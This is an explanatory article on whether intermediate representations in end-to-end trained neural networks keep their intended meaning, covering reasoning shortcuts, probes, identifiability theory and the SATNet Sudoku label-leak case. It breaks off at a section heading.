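# Whether intermediate representations in end-to-end trained networks retain their intended meaning

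## Intermediate representations, end-to-end training and probes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It computes its output in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. An intermediate representation is the set of values that the network computes between its input and its final output, either at a chosen layer or between two groups of layers.

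Designers often group a network's layers into modules and give each module a job. For example, one module might locate the cars and pedestrians in a camera image, and the next might plan a path around them. The intended meaning of the numbers passed between the modules is what the designer wants those numbers to represent, but training does not always give them that meaning.

### What the final loss corrects

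Pick one intermediate representation and call it $z$. The part of the network before it is the encoder, $f$, and the part after it is the head, $g$. For an input $x$ the network computes

$$z = f(x;\theta_f), \qquad \hat y = g(z;\theta_g),$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the two parts. Training also needs a loss $L(\hat y, y)$, a number that measures how far the output $\hat y$ lies from the correct answer $y$. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe the standard procedure: run a small batch of examples forward through the network, compute the loss at the output, work backwards with the chain rule to find how the loss depends on each parameter, and move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In end-to-end training, all stages change together and the error of the final output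 is the only error. For the encoder's parameters, the chain rule then has the form

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\;\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial z}\;\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_f}.$$

The end-to-end loss does not include the correct value of $z$. Training corrects the encoder only to the extent that changing $z$ would change the output. Two encoders whose heads produce the same outputs therefore have the same loss, however a person would interpret their values of $z$.

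Intermediate supervision adds a term for $z$ to the training loss. If the designer has labels $c$ for what $z$ should stand for, training can minimise $L(\hat y, y) + \lambda\,\ell(z, c)$, where $\ell$ measures the error in $z$ and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts.

Glasmachers (2017) wrote in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that a module's role "is only suggested by the pre-defined network structure", and that even checking whether the module has taken on that role is hard. His test networks illustrate this, although he used them to study training difficulty. He chained small modules, each of which was supposed to copy one of ten symbols from its input to its output, and the loss compared only the two ends of the chain. A first module that shuffled the symbols and a second that unshuffled them would have scored perfectly. He found that training difficulty rose roughly tenfold with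 each added module. That result is not a general rule, since much deeper networks now train well end to end, but the point about roles does not depend on it.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the term "end-to-end" overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, because many driving systems described that way keep structured intermediate stages, some with their own training signals. Such systems train their stages jointly, but they do not rely on the final loss alone to determine what every stage represents.

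### Why designers leave out the intermediate labels

Self-driving cars are the clearest case because end-to-end systems can still be compared with the older modular design. In that design, a perception module passes boxes around objects to a prediction module, which passes expected movements to a planner. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that errors compound and information gets lost from one module to the next. They also note that engineers tune the detector for a detection score but the planner for safety and comfort, and improving one need not improve the other. Guan and colleagues add that earlier stages may simplify the scene and discard information the planner needs.

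*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) argues for dropping intermediate targets such as lane detection altogether, because people choose them for being easy to interpret, which does not guarantee that they serve the driving best. The team at NVIDIA trained a nine-layer network to turn camera images into steering commands, using about 72 hours of recorded driving and the human driver's steering angle as the only training signal. On a typical road test the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. This was impressive for its date, but the paper does not compare the network with a modular system, so it does not test the claim that internal stages perform better without intermediate targets. The engineers had designed the last three layers as a controller and the earlier ones as a feature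 extractor, but they noted that after end-to-end training they could no longer clearly separate the two.

Then there is money. Someone has to draw the boxes and trace the movements of every car in the training data. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) counts freedom from this work as the reason end-to-end systems can grow quickly with more data, and *EponaV2* (2026), which presents a driving model trained without manual perception labels, gives the same motive. There are half-measures: *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends careful manual labels for rare or safety-critical scenes and automated or approximate ones for the rest. Outside driving the bill can be worse. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that a sufficiently flexible encoder might fit the labels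 on every combination of concepts that annotators have covered and go wrong on the others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. (A concept, in this literature, is a named quantity that people understand, such as "red light", which the designer assigns to one unit or slot of the network.)

Dropping the labels does not necessarily make the output less accurate. *World4Drive* (2025), another planner that uses no manual perception labels, reports relative reductions of 18.1% in the distance between planned and recorded paths and 46.7% in the collision rate. Both figures evaluate the final plan, so they may be enough for a designer who cares only about the plan.

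### Two digits and their sum

A much smaller task makes the problem visible. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on pairs of images of handwritten digits. The encoder processes each image separately and is supposed to put the digit it shows into a slot. The head is a fixed rule that adds the two slots. Nobody labels the digits; the training data contain only the images and the correct sums. (In the original system each slot holds a probability for each of the ten digits, but a single number per slot is enough to follow the argument.)

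Marconato and colleagues cut the training set down to two examples:

- an image of a 4 and an image of a 5, with the sum 9;
- an image of a 3 and an image of a 2, with the sum 5.

An encoder that reads the digits correctly gets both sums right. So does an encoder that turns 2 into 4, 3 into 1, 4 into 3 and 5 into 6. For the first example its slots hold 3 and 6, which add up to 9, and for the second they hold 1 and 4, which add up to 5. This encoder gets every digit wrong, but the final loss cannot distinguish it from the correct one because both sums are right. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a wrong assignment of concepts to inputs that still gives correct final outputs.

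Two examples are far fewer than a network would normally train on. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) uses 6,000 random pairs, and extra pairs can rule out wrong mappings. An image of a 3 beside an image of a 5 would expose this one, since the slots would add up to 7 instead of 8. But a wrong mapping can persist with any amount of data if the task treats two concepts alike. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops correctly every time. If an engineer then moved its encoder into an ambulance, with a new rule that allows driving through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

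### Three questions about a slot

"Does the slot still mean what it should?" runs together three questions that have separate answers:

1. Can a person read the slot as intended, using the reading that the designer fixed in advance?
2. Can a newly trained decoder recover the intended quantity from the slot, in whatever form the encoder has stored it?
3. Does the head use the slot as that quantity when it computes the output?

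The digit task is small enough that the answers can be worked out by hand. The table covers five possible networks that all give the right sums on the two training examples.

| Slot contents for images of 2, 3, 4, 5 | Head | Readable as intended? | Recoverable by a new decoder? | Used as the digit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | fixed adder | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, 1, 3, 6 | fixed adder | no | yes | no |
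| 4, 1, 3, 6 | trained head that has learned this code | no | yes | yes |
| 4, 1, 5, 4 | fixed adder | no | not 2 from 5 | no |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | trained head that works from the images directly | yes | yes | no |

With slot contents 4, 1, 3 and 6, the decoder can recover every digit without error by using a lookup table in which 4 stands for two, 1 for three, 3 for four and 6 for five. The adder has no such table and adds the slot contents directly. Suppose the network is shown a 3 and a 2, so that the slots hold 1 and 4, and the 4 is then overwritten with a 6, the code for five. A head that used the digits that the slots encode would now output 3 + 5 = 8, but the adder outputs 1 + 6 = 7. A trained head, with parameters of its own, could have learned the lookup table and would output 8. That network would do the arithmetic correctly, using a code that its designer did not choose.

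The contents 4, 1, 5, 4 also satisfy both training sums, as 5 + 4 and 1 + 4. Here the encoder puts the same number in the slot for images of a 2 and of a 5, so no decoder can separate them again. Marconato and colleagues explain that relabelling the slots after training therefore works if the encoder has shuffled the digits but fails if it has merged some of them.

Designers are most likely to overlook the case in the last row. Suppose they pay for digit labels and train the slots to match them, but also connect the head directly to the images. The labels would make the slots represent the correct digits, but they wouldn't make the head use the slots. The head may compute the sum from the images alone, in which case overwriting the slots wouldn't change the output.

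The same distinctions apply to real representations, though these have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one and the answers come in degrees. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that research on language models often conflates two claims. The first, representation formation, is that a simple decoder can extract a feature from a representation. The second, representation use, is that the rest of the network relies on that feature. These match recovery and use in the digit task. Readability applies only when a designer has fixed a meaning beforehand.

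Philosophers draw a similar distinction between carrying information about something and representing it. Almost everything carries information about something, because almost everything correlates with something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works. A walker uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so for Yetman the map represents only the streets.

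It is easy to confuse whether a feature can be recovered from a layer with whether later layers use it. For example, Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activity of the NVIDIA network's first two convolutional layers for a picture of an unpaved road. The outline of the road stood out clearly, although nobody had trained the network to detect outlines, and they took this to demonstrate that it had learned to detect useful road features on its own. The picture suggests that the outline can be recovered from those layers, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

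### Probes and the other evidence

Researchers usually test whether a property can be recovered from a representation by using a probe, or probing classifier. They freeze a trained network, run it on examples for which the property is known, and record the intermediate representations. They then train a separate model to predict the property from those recordings and test it on new examples. Its average error on the new examples is its held-out loss. The lookup table for the shuffled digits is a probe of the simplest kind. A property counts as decodable if a stated kind of probe predicts it better than a stated baseline. The kind of probe matters because a more powerful one may succeed where a simple one fails. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the method's main limitation is that researchers train the probe separately from the original network, so its success shows a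 correlation between the representation and the property but doesn't establish whether the network uses that information.

Researchers also use other evidence besides probes. Mathematical results establish when correct final outputs guarantee correct intermediate values and when they do not. In some experiments, such as the one with digits, researchers know the true intermediate answers and can compare the slots with them directly. In networks with named concept units, they look for leakage, where a unit carries information beyond its named concept and the head uses it. Researchers also probe the same network before and after end-to-end training. If the old probe fails on the retrained network but a new one succeeds, this suggests drift, meaning that the network still encodes the information but in a different way. To test directly whether the network uses a representation, researchers intervene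 on it, for example by overwriting the 4 with a 6, and observe how the output changes.

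## Theory: what training on the final output does and does not fix

The final loss depends on the encoder $f$ and the head $g$ only through the output $g(f(x))$. How much the encoder can change without changing that output depends mainly on whether the head is trained or fixed (as the adder is in the digit task).

### A trained head can undo any invertible change

Take a function $h$ that never sends two different representations to the same place, so that it has an inverse $h^{-1}$. Put $h$ after the encoder and $h^{-1}$ before the head. The new encoder is $f'(x) = h(f(x))$, the new head is $g'(z) = g(h^{-1}(z))$, and

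$$g'(f'(x)) = g\big(h^{-1}(h(f(x)))\big) = g(f(x)).$$

The equation holds for every input, including inputs outside the training data, so no test of the outputs can tell the two networks apart.

Suppose a representation should hold a car's position and speed, in that order, and that for some image these are 3 and 1. Let $h$ replace the two numbers with their sum and difference, so that the encoder now stores 4 and 2. The new head recovers the position as (4 + 2)/2 and the speed as (4 − 2)/2. Anyone who reads the first number as the position now gets 4 instead of 3, although the head uses both quantities and a new decoder could recover them exactly. More training data would not help, because the original and changed networks give the same output for every image.

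The argument only works if the architecture can represent $f'$ and $g'$. It usually can when $h$ is linear. If the encoder ends with weighted sums and the head begins with them, the weights on either side can incorporate $h$ and its inverse. An encoder that ends by replacing negative values with zero allows fewer choices of $h$, because mixing its units would often require negative values. Its units can still be reordered and rescaled, so the loss still doesn't determine what each unit represents. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, doesn't favor one rotated version of a linear code over another, because a rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

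*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a result by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) for trained heads with named concepts: if a task allows no deterministic combination of wrong concepts and a head that compensates for them, it allows no probabilistic one either, and the labels determine the concepts. But a head that can learn any function can compensate for any shuffling of the concept vectors, so a designer has to restrict the network by something other than the final loss to meet this condition.

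### A fixed head leaves less freedom, but often some

Now let $g$ be a known rule that training cannot alter, and let $f^*(x)$ be the true concepts in input $x$. Assume that the label depends on the input only through those concepts. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues give the condition for an optimum. The network assigns the highest possible likelihood to the correct labels exactly when

$$g(f(x)) = g(f^*(x))$$

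for almost every input that the data source can produce. The true encoder $f^*$ meets this condition, but it may have company. Suppose two concept vectors $a$ and $b$ have the same label. Take $f^*$ and alter it so that it outputs $b$ wherever it used to output $a$. Every label is still correct, and the concepts are wrong for all the altered inputs. The final loss therefore cannot single out the true encoder if the rule sends several concept vectors to one label, even with unlimited data.

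This result shows that a wrong encoder can be optimal, assuming an encoder flexible enough to represent any function. It leaves open whether gradient descent would find that encoder or the true one.

### Counting the wrong mappings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned the condition into a count. Describe an encoder by a mapping $\alpha$ from the true concept vector $c$ to the vector that ends up in the slots. The encoder is deterministic if a given $c$ always leads to the same slot contents. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of mappings that the architecture can represent and $S$ the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data. The number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts is

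$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal A} \mathbb 1\big\{\, g(\alpha(c)) = g(c) \ \text{ for every } c \in S \,\big\} \; - \; 1.$$

The term in braces is 1 if the mapping gives the correct label on all the training data and 0 otherwise. The final $-1$ excludes the intended mapping, $\alpha(c) = c$, which always meets this condition.

When the training data contain every concept vector and the encoder is unrestricted, the number of valid mappings is a product over the labels. If $M$ concept vectors share a label, the encoder can map each one to any of the $M$, so that label contributes a factor of $M^M$.

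The smallest interesting case is XOR. Two images each show a bit, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| True bits | Label | Slot contents that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

Each row has two choices, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 256 possible mappings fit the labels perfectly. One is the intended mapping and the other 15 are shortcuts. Only three of the shortcuts keep all four cases distinct: one swaps (0, 0) with (1, 1), another swaps (0, 1) with (1, 0), and the third does both. The other 12 merge at least two cases, which loses information that no decoder can restore.

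The number of shortcuts falls from 15 to one if the network applies the same encoder to each bit separately. Such an encoder can map a bit in only four ways: keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The two constant outputs fail because they make the XOR 0 every time. Flipping is the one shortcut that works, because two flipped bits differ exactly when the originals do.

The gap is much wider in larger tasks. For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, with all 100 pairs in the training data, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ valid mappings for an unrestricted encoder that sees both images at once. If a single encoder reads each digit separately, only the correct mapping is valid, because the sum of two equal digits determines the digit. For example, two 7s must add up to 14, so the encoder must map each one to 7.

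For shortcuts that only shuffle values, such as the flipped bits, theory also describes what the network should output. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) treat the relabellings that leave every output unchanged as symmetries of the task and average the encoder's predictions over them. For a pair of different bits, the averaged encoder assigns probability one half each to 0, 1 and 1, 0. The label is still certain, but the slot probabilities now reflect the uncertainty that the training data justify. The method covers only invertible relabellings, which are 3 of the 15 XOR shortcuts.

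### When the labels do determine the concepts

The count covers deterministic encoders, but real encoders usually output probabilities, and a network might blend several mappings. The survey by Marconato and colleagues sets out when ruling out the deterministic shortcuts is enough. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The label depends on the input only through the true concepts.
- Each input shows one definite concept vector.
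- Each concept vector gives one definite label, and the head follows the same rule.
- The head loses confidence when the encoder hedges between concept vectors that have different labels.

The last assumption is called extremality. If the encoder divides its probability between the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), an adder that works with probabilities divides its answer between the sums 1 and 2, so neither sum reaches probability one. Heads based on probabilistic logic behave this way, as do some based on fuzzy logic.

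Under these assumptions, if the number of deterministic shortcuts is zero, every network that reaches the maximum likelihood has the true encoder. Any measure that reduces this number to zero therefore guarantees correct concepts in such networks. However, the theorem assumes a perfect optimum and unlimited data, so it does not cover a network with 99% label accuracy.

### How wrong the concepts can be at zero label loss

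Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that the damage can be unlimited when the count isn't zero, in a theorem that the survey by Marconato and colleagues restates. The label risk is the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$, and the concept risk is the average of $-\log p(\text{true concept vector})$. If some labels in the data are compatible with more than one concept vector, an unrestricted encoder can have a label risk of zero and an arbitrarily large concept risk.

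XOR shows how the concept loss can grow without limit while the label loss stays at 0. Suppose the true bits are (0, 1), and the encoder gives that vector a probability of 0.001 and (1, 0) a probability of 0.999. Both vectors have the label 1, so the head gives the right label a probability of 1 and the label loss is 0. The concept loss is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. If the true vector's probability is one in a million, the loss is about 13.8, and because the loss is logarithmic, it goes to infinity as that probability approaches 0. Measured as the share of wrong concepts, the error cannot exceed 100%, but an encoder that flips every bit reaches it.

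A restricted encoder can do much better, as Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in another result that the survey covers. Suppose the input consists of $k$ separate pieces, such as $k$ images of digits, and one shared encoder reads each of them. The head has to give different labels to $(c, c, \dots, c)$ and $(c', c', \dots, c')$ whenever $c$ and $c'$ differ. Then, as the label error approaches zero,

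$$\text{concept error} \;\le\; \text{constant} \times (\text{label error})^{1/k}.$$

The sum of two digits passes the test because $c + c$ is different for every digit. XOR fails it because 0, 0 and 1, 1 share a label. Because of the exponent, a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of roughly 10% with two digits and 30% with four, ignoring the constant. In the two-digit case, a shared encoder that misreads a digit one time in ten misreads both copies of it only one time in a hundred. Wang and colleagues also bounded the number of training examples needed, which grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable concept error. This is one of the few guarantees for finite data, though it assumes that training finds an encoder with no label errors on the training set. The guarantee also depends on which combinations the data contain. The two-example digit task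 has a shared encoder and an adder, but it still has shortcuts because neither example shows the same digit twice.

### Rules, data and extra tasks that remove shortcuts

The rule itself makes the largest difference. Marconato and colleagues compare $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are bits, with $Y = C_1 \text{ OR } C_2$. The first rule gives the four combinations of bits four different labels, 0 to 3, so a correct label pins down both bits. Under the second rule three combinations share the label 1, and an unrestricted encoder can confuse them freely. The counting formula puts numbers on this, assuming that all combinations occur in training:

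| Rule | Shortcuts, unrestricted encoder | Shortcuts, one encoder applied to each bit |
|---|---|---|
| $2C_1 + C_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $C_1 + C_2$ | 3 | 0 |
| $C_1$ OR $C_2$ | 26 | 0 |
| $C_1$ XOR $C_2$ | 15 | 1 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,535 | 0 |

Reading each bit separately solves the problem for almost every rule in the table, including OR, but a designer can only do this if the input comes in pieces. The car that stops for pedestrians or red lights also follows an OR rule, yet one camera image shows the whole street, and nobody can give the pedestrian detector an image that contains only the pedestrians. Sometimes an extra rule helps instead, such as the survey's suggestion that red and green lights can't be on together. An encoder that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever someone steps into the road at a green light, provided that the training data include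 such scenes.

More varied data also reduce the number of mappings that fit. In the digit task, the two training pairs were 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 mappings of the four digits fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Adding a third pair, a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, cuts the 60 to 6. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 leaves only the correct mapping, because the 5 must then be read as five, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2. The survey uses the same two extra pairs.

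The other way to add evidence is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that when a network is trained on several tasks jointly, a mapping remains possible only if it gives the right labels for all of them. Some second tasks rule out more mappings than others. If the network must also answer whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 of the 60 mappings for the two original pairs remain, including one that turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 4, 3 and 6. If the second task is instead to predict the product of the digits, only 4 remain.

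For these two pairs, sum and product together do not rule out every incorrect mapping, although the survey states that they do. Addition and multiplication both ignore order, so an encoder that swaps 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets every sum and product right. Adding another pair, such as the 5 and the 3, rules out these swaps, as does the comparison task, because it depends on order.

### Checking a task before training

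These counts don't require a trained network, so a designer could in principle check a task for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues treat this check as a constraint satisfaction problem. The unknowns are the values the encoder assigns to each kind of input, and the constraints come from the labels and the rule. The task is free of shortcuts if exactly one assignment satisfies all the constraints. Most of their theorems cover only one-to-one assignments, in which no two kinds of input share a value.

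One way to test for shortcuts is to swap two values in a valid assignment and check whether the result is still valid. If it is, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that in a shortcut-free task every such swap must break a constraint, but this condition isn't sufficient. In their counterexample, the values of three inputs must increase by one at each step, with 0 following 2. The intended values are 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy all the constraints. These shortcuts change all three values at once, so swapping two at a time doesn't reveal them. No complete list of conditions that would guarantee a single solution is known.

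Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check it quickly, but in general nobody knows a comparably short proof that there is none. Counting the shortcuts is harder still. On eight small benchmarks, however, a program took less than 0.6 seconds each, with the search capped at 10,000 alternatives. All eight tasks had shortcuts without the one-to-one requirement, but two arithmetic tasks on handwritten digits had none with it. For XOR, the program found exactly one shortcut, which flips the bits.

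If a task fails the check, a few concept labels may repair it. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four inputs in two pairs, where each pair must add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy this constraint. Fixing the value of one input leaves two assignments, and fixing a second input, from the other pair, leaves one. But in a driving task with 21 concepts, their repair procedure had to fix all 21, so every concept needed a label.

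The driving figures deserve less weight than the arithmetic ones because the driving constraints come from between two and eight made-up samples, and real training data would rule out more assignments. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* also objects to the part of the analysis that sorts shortcuts by symmetry. That part's definition of symmetry assumes that all concepts share one set of values, but the benchmarks that go beyond arithmetic mix colours with shapes or consist of separate yes-or-no detectors. Padding the value sets to a common size makes the definition applicable, but on one benchmark symmetry then fails to explain 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, compared with 0% under a definition that lets each concept have its own values.

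### Information that the label does not need

The results so far concern whether the slots hold the right values. A weaker requirement is that the slots contain the information somewhere. Information theory gives limits on this that apply to both trained and fixed heads.

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$ on average, in bits. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem which states that processing cannot create information. The encoder computes $z$ from $x$ and nothing else, so for the true concepts $c$

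$$I(c; z) \;\le\; I(c; x).$$

A later layer can make a concept easier to extract, but by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the concept than the input does. Applying the same theorem to the head gives $I(y;\hat y) \le I(y;z)$, so if the output $\hat y$ is always right, the representation $z$ must determine the label $y$. These inequalities set an upper and a lower limit on the information in the representation, and the final loss is the same anywhere between them.

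For two fair bits and their XOR, a mapping that fits the labels perfectly keeps between 1 and 2 bits of information about the input. Of the 16 such mappings, 4 keep both bits, 8 keep 1.5 bits and 4 keep only the label, which is 1 bit. For two random digits and their sum, the range is about 4.0 to 6.6 bits.

The inequality rules out gains in information but does not require any loss, since an invertible encoder preserves every bit. End-to-end training therefore need not remove information that the label doesn't need. The final loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping this surplus, so what happens to it depends on the architecture, the starting parameters and the course of training. Mutual information also does not measure how hard the information is to extract. A thoroughly scrambled code can contain all the information in theory while no practical decoder can recover it, which is why work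 with probes needs a notion of usable information.

A designer who wants the network to keep the surplus information has to train for it. One option is a reconstruction loss, which measures how well a second network can rebuild the input from the slots and some extra variables for style, such as handwriting. Marconato and colleagues prove that, if the network separates content from style, minimising this loss rules out every mapping that merges two concept vectors from the training data. In the XOR task with the unrestricted encoder, that would remove the 12 shortcuts that merge vectors and leave the 3 that only shuffle them. The slots would then preserve the information, but a person reading them could still get the wrong bits. Marconato and colleagues also warn that the reconstruction loss can be difficult to minimise for complex inputs.

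### What training reaches in practice

Most of these theorems describe which encoders would be optimal, but training may not reach all of them. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* compares theory and training directly on arithmetic with handwritten digits, using ten training runs per task. In 94 cases the network had the right answer but the wrong digits, and in all of them the correct answer was a product equal to zero. Such products constrain the digits least, because once one factor is zero the other can be anything. Changing the rule so that 7 took the role of zero moved all the shortcuts accordingly. According to the theory, the architecture could also have represented shortcuts at twelve other answers, but the trained networks produced none there.

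Ordinary misreadings explain part of even the cluster at zero, because a misreading seldom leaves a product unchanged unless the product is zero. A simulation with independent errors at the networks' error rates produced 6.2 such cases per run, compared with 9.4 in the real networks, so training added about 50%. The count is best read as a list of possible failures that doesn't include their probabilities.

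Training can also fail to reach the optimum. The outputs are then wrong, so the designer at least finds out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compared end-to-end training with training a system in meaningful parts. They were interested in self-driving cars, which need extremely high accuracy, and constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples.

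Parity is the standard example of a task that defeats gradient-based training. The input is a long string of bits, and the label states whether the number of 1s within a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the relevant bits still can't predict the label better than chance. The parities of any two different subsets also agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. A network that hasn't yet found the subset therefore gets almost the same average gradient whichever subset is the true one, and the part of the gradient that depends on the subset shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. Gradient descent fails even though the labels contain enough information to identify the subset. Each label gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can solve the system with roughly as many examples as there are bits.

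A problem that is unlearnable from final answers alone can become learnable when the training data include the intermediate steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) considers models that learn to write out intermediate results before the final answer. For parity, these could be the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. Each step depends on two earlier values and is easy to learn. The paper proves that models trained on the steps can learn any problem that breaks down into a manageable number of simple steps, each of which uses only a few earlier results.

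Both learnability results are about specially chosen or constructed worst cases, and they don't imply that a given practical task is one of them. The driving systems that plan well without manual perception labels suggest that many practical tasks are not. The two results do show that intermediate labels can be worth collecting even for a designer who cares only about the final output.

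## Experiments that check intermediate outputs against known answers

To find out which encoders training produces, researchers build tasks with known intermediate answers, leave those answers out of the training loss, and compare them with each module's output after training. They don't need a probe because the designer has already fixed how to read the output. For example, they can check directly whether a slot meant to hold the digit 7 does. These comparisons mainly test whether a person can read the representation as intended.

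### A Sudoku solver that received digit labels by accident

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and three co-authors published in 2019, is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its variables are true or false, and its adjustable weights act as logical clauses. Given the values of some variables, it searches for values of the others that satisfy as many clauses as possible. It smooths the search so that gradients can pass through it. A Sudoku board needs 729 variables, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 81 cells. After training on 9,000 boards, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones without having the rules programmed in.

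Wang and his co-authors then replaced the given digits with pictures of handwritten ones. A convolutional network passed its prediction for each picture to the SATNet layer, and the combined system solved 63.2% of new boards. This looked like strong evidence that a network could learn to recognize digits and play Sudoku together, from solved boards alone.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a paper first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, found that the training loss had contained the digit labels all along. The layer outputs values for all 81 cells, including the ones it was given, and the loss compared every cell with the solved board:

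$$L=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{given}}\mathrm{BCE}(z_i,l_i)\;+\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{blank}}\mathrm{BCE}(z_o,l_o).$$

Here $z$ is the output for a variable, $l$ is its correct value, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures the error. When the inputs are symbols, the first sum is always zero, because SATNet copies the given cells to its output unchanged. When the inputs are pictures, SATNet copies the digit reader's prediction instead, so the first sum directly penalises the reader if it gives a picture of a 7 a low probability of being a 7. This is intermediate supervision. The boards had 36.2 given cells on average, so the training set contained roughly 326,000 labelled pictures.

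Chang and colleagues masked the given cells, which removes the first sum, and trained both versions with ten random seeds. On the symbol task, test accuracy was 97.6% with or without the mask. On the picture task, it fell from 11.9% to 0.0% with the mask, and the digit reader never did better than chance. Even with the leaked labels, 8 of the 10 seeds failed completely, which explains why the average was so far below the published 63.2%. In the two runs that worked, the reader learned the digits from the leaked labels before the system began to solve boards.

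The seed failures were a separate problem. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced them to a bug in the gradient code and to when the program read out its predictions for the given cells. With both corrected, the system trained with digit labels solved 66.5% of boards, with little variation between runs. Without the labels, even the corrected system solved none and read only 11.6% of the given digits correctly, about the same as guessing among nine digits.

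Two of the four referees for NeurIPS's *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2020) objected to the word "leak". They said the SATNet paper had never claimed to solve symbol grounding, the problem of connecting a symbol, such as the variable for 7, to what it stands for. In their view, the experiment with pictures was meant to show that the layer could work inside a larger network, and supervision was meant to flow back to the digit reader. The dispute was over whether "end-to-end" requires only that gradients pass through every stage, or also that the training data contain no intermediate labels. The referees did not dispute the measurements. Their objection is a fair defense of the SATNet paper, but it does not change the main finding that the variables meant the right digits because the training loss contained the digits.

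Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test. The network receives one picture of a digit, classifies it using ten input variables, and has to learn which input variable corresponds to which of ten output variables. Only the output has a label. When the digit classifier and the SATNet layer both had a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs failed. Making the classifier's learning rate a hundred times lower raised average accuracy to 96.3% with no failures, and further tuning raised it to 99.1%. But this accuracy doesn't establish that the input variables have their intended meaning, because the SATNet layer is also trained and can learn to undo any shuffling of the digits.

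### Learning the digits from the pictures themselves

One referee doubted that any architecture could learn the masked task from 9,000 boards. Topan and colleagues achieved this a year later on the same boards by using the similarity between pictures of the same digit, which is not part of the final loss.

The method first clusters the digit images without labels and trains a small digit reader to reproduce the clusters. The reader can then tell a 3 from an 8, but the clusters are not yet matched to digits. Next, the method freezes the reader and trains the SATNet layer with a loss that accepts any consistent renaming of the digits, which is possible because Sudoku's rules treat all nine digits alike. It then matches each cluster to a digit by comparing the predictions for the blank cells with the solved boards. Finally, it fixes this matching and trains the whole system with the ordinary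 loss.

The network solved 64.8% of boards (62.8% without a small correcting layer) and read 98.9% of given digits correctly, almost the same as with digit labels. However, the method needs clusters that are about 88% accurate, and 4 of 10 clustering runs fell short. Handwritten digits are also an easy case, because the most obvious differences between the pictures are close to the ones that matter for the task. With street scenes, a clustering algorithm might instead group the pictures by weather or time of day.

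The masked SATNet got both the digits and the boards wrong, so its failure was visible in the final output. A system that gives good final answers but bad intermediate ones is more troublesome for a designer.

### Modules that give good answers without doing their jobs

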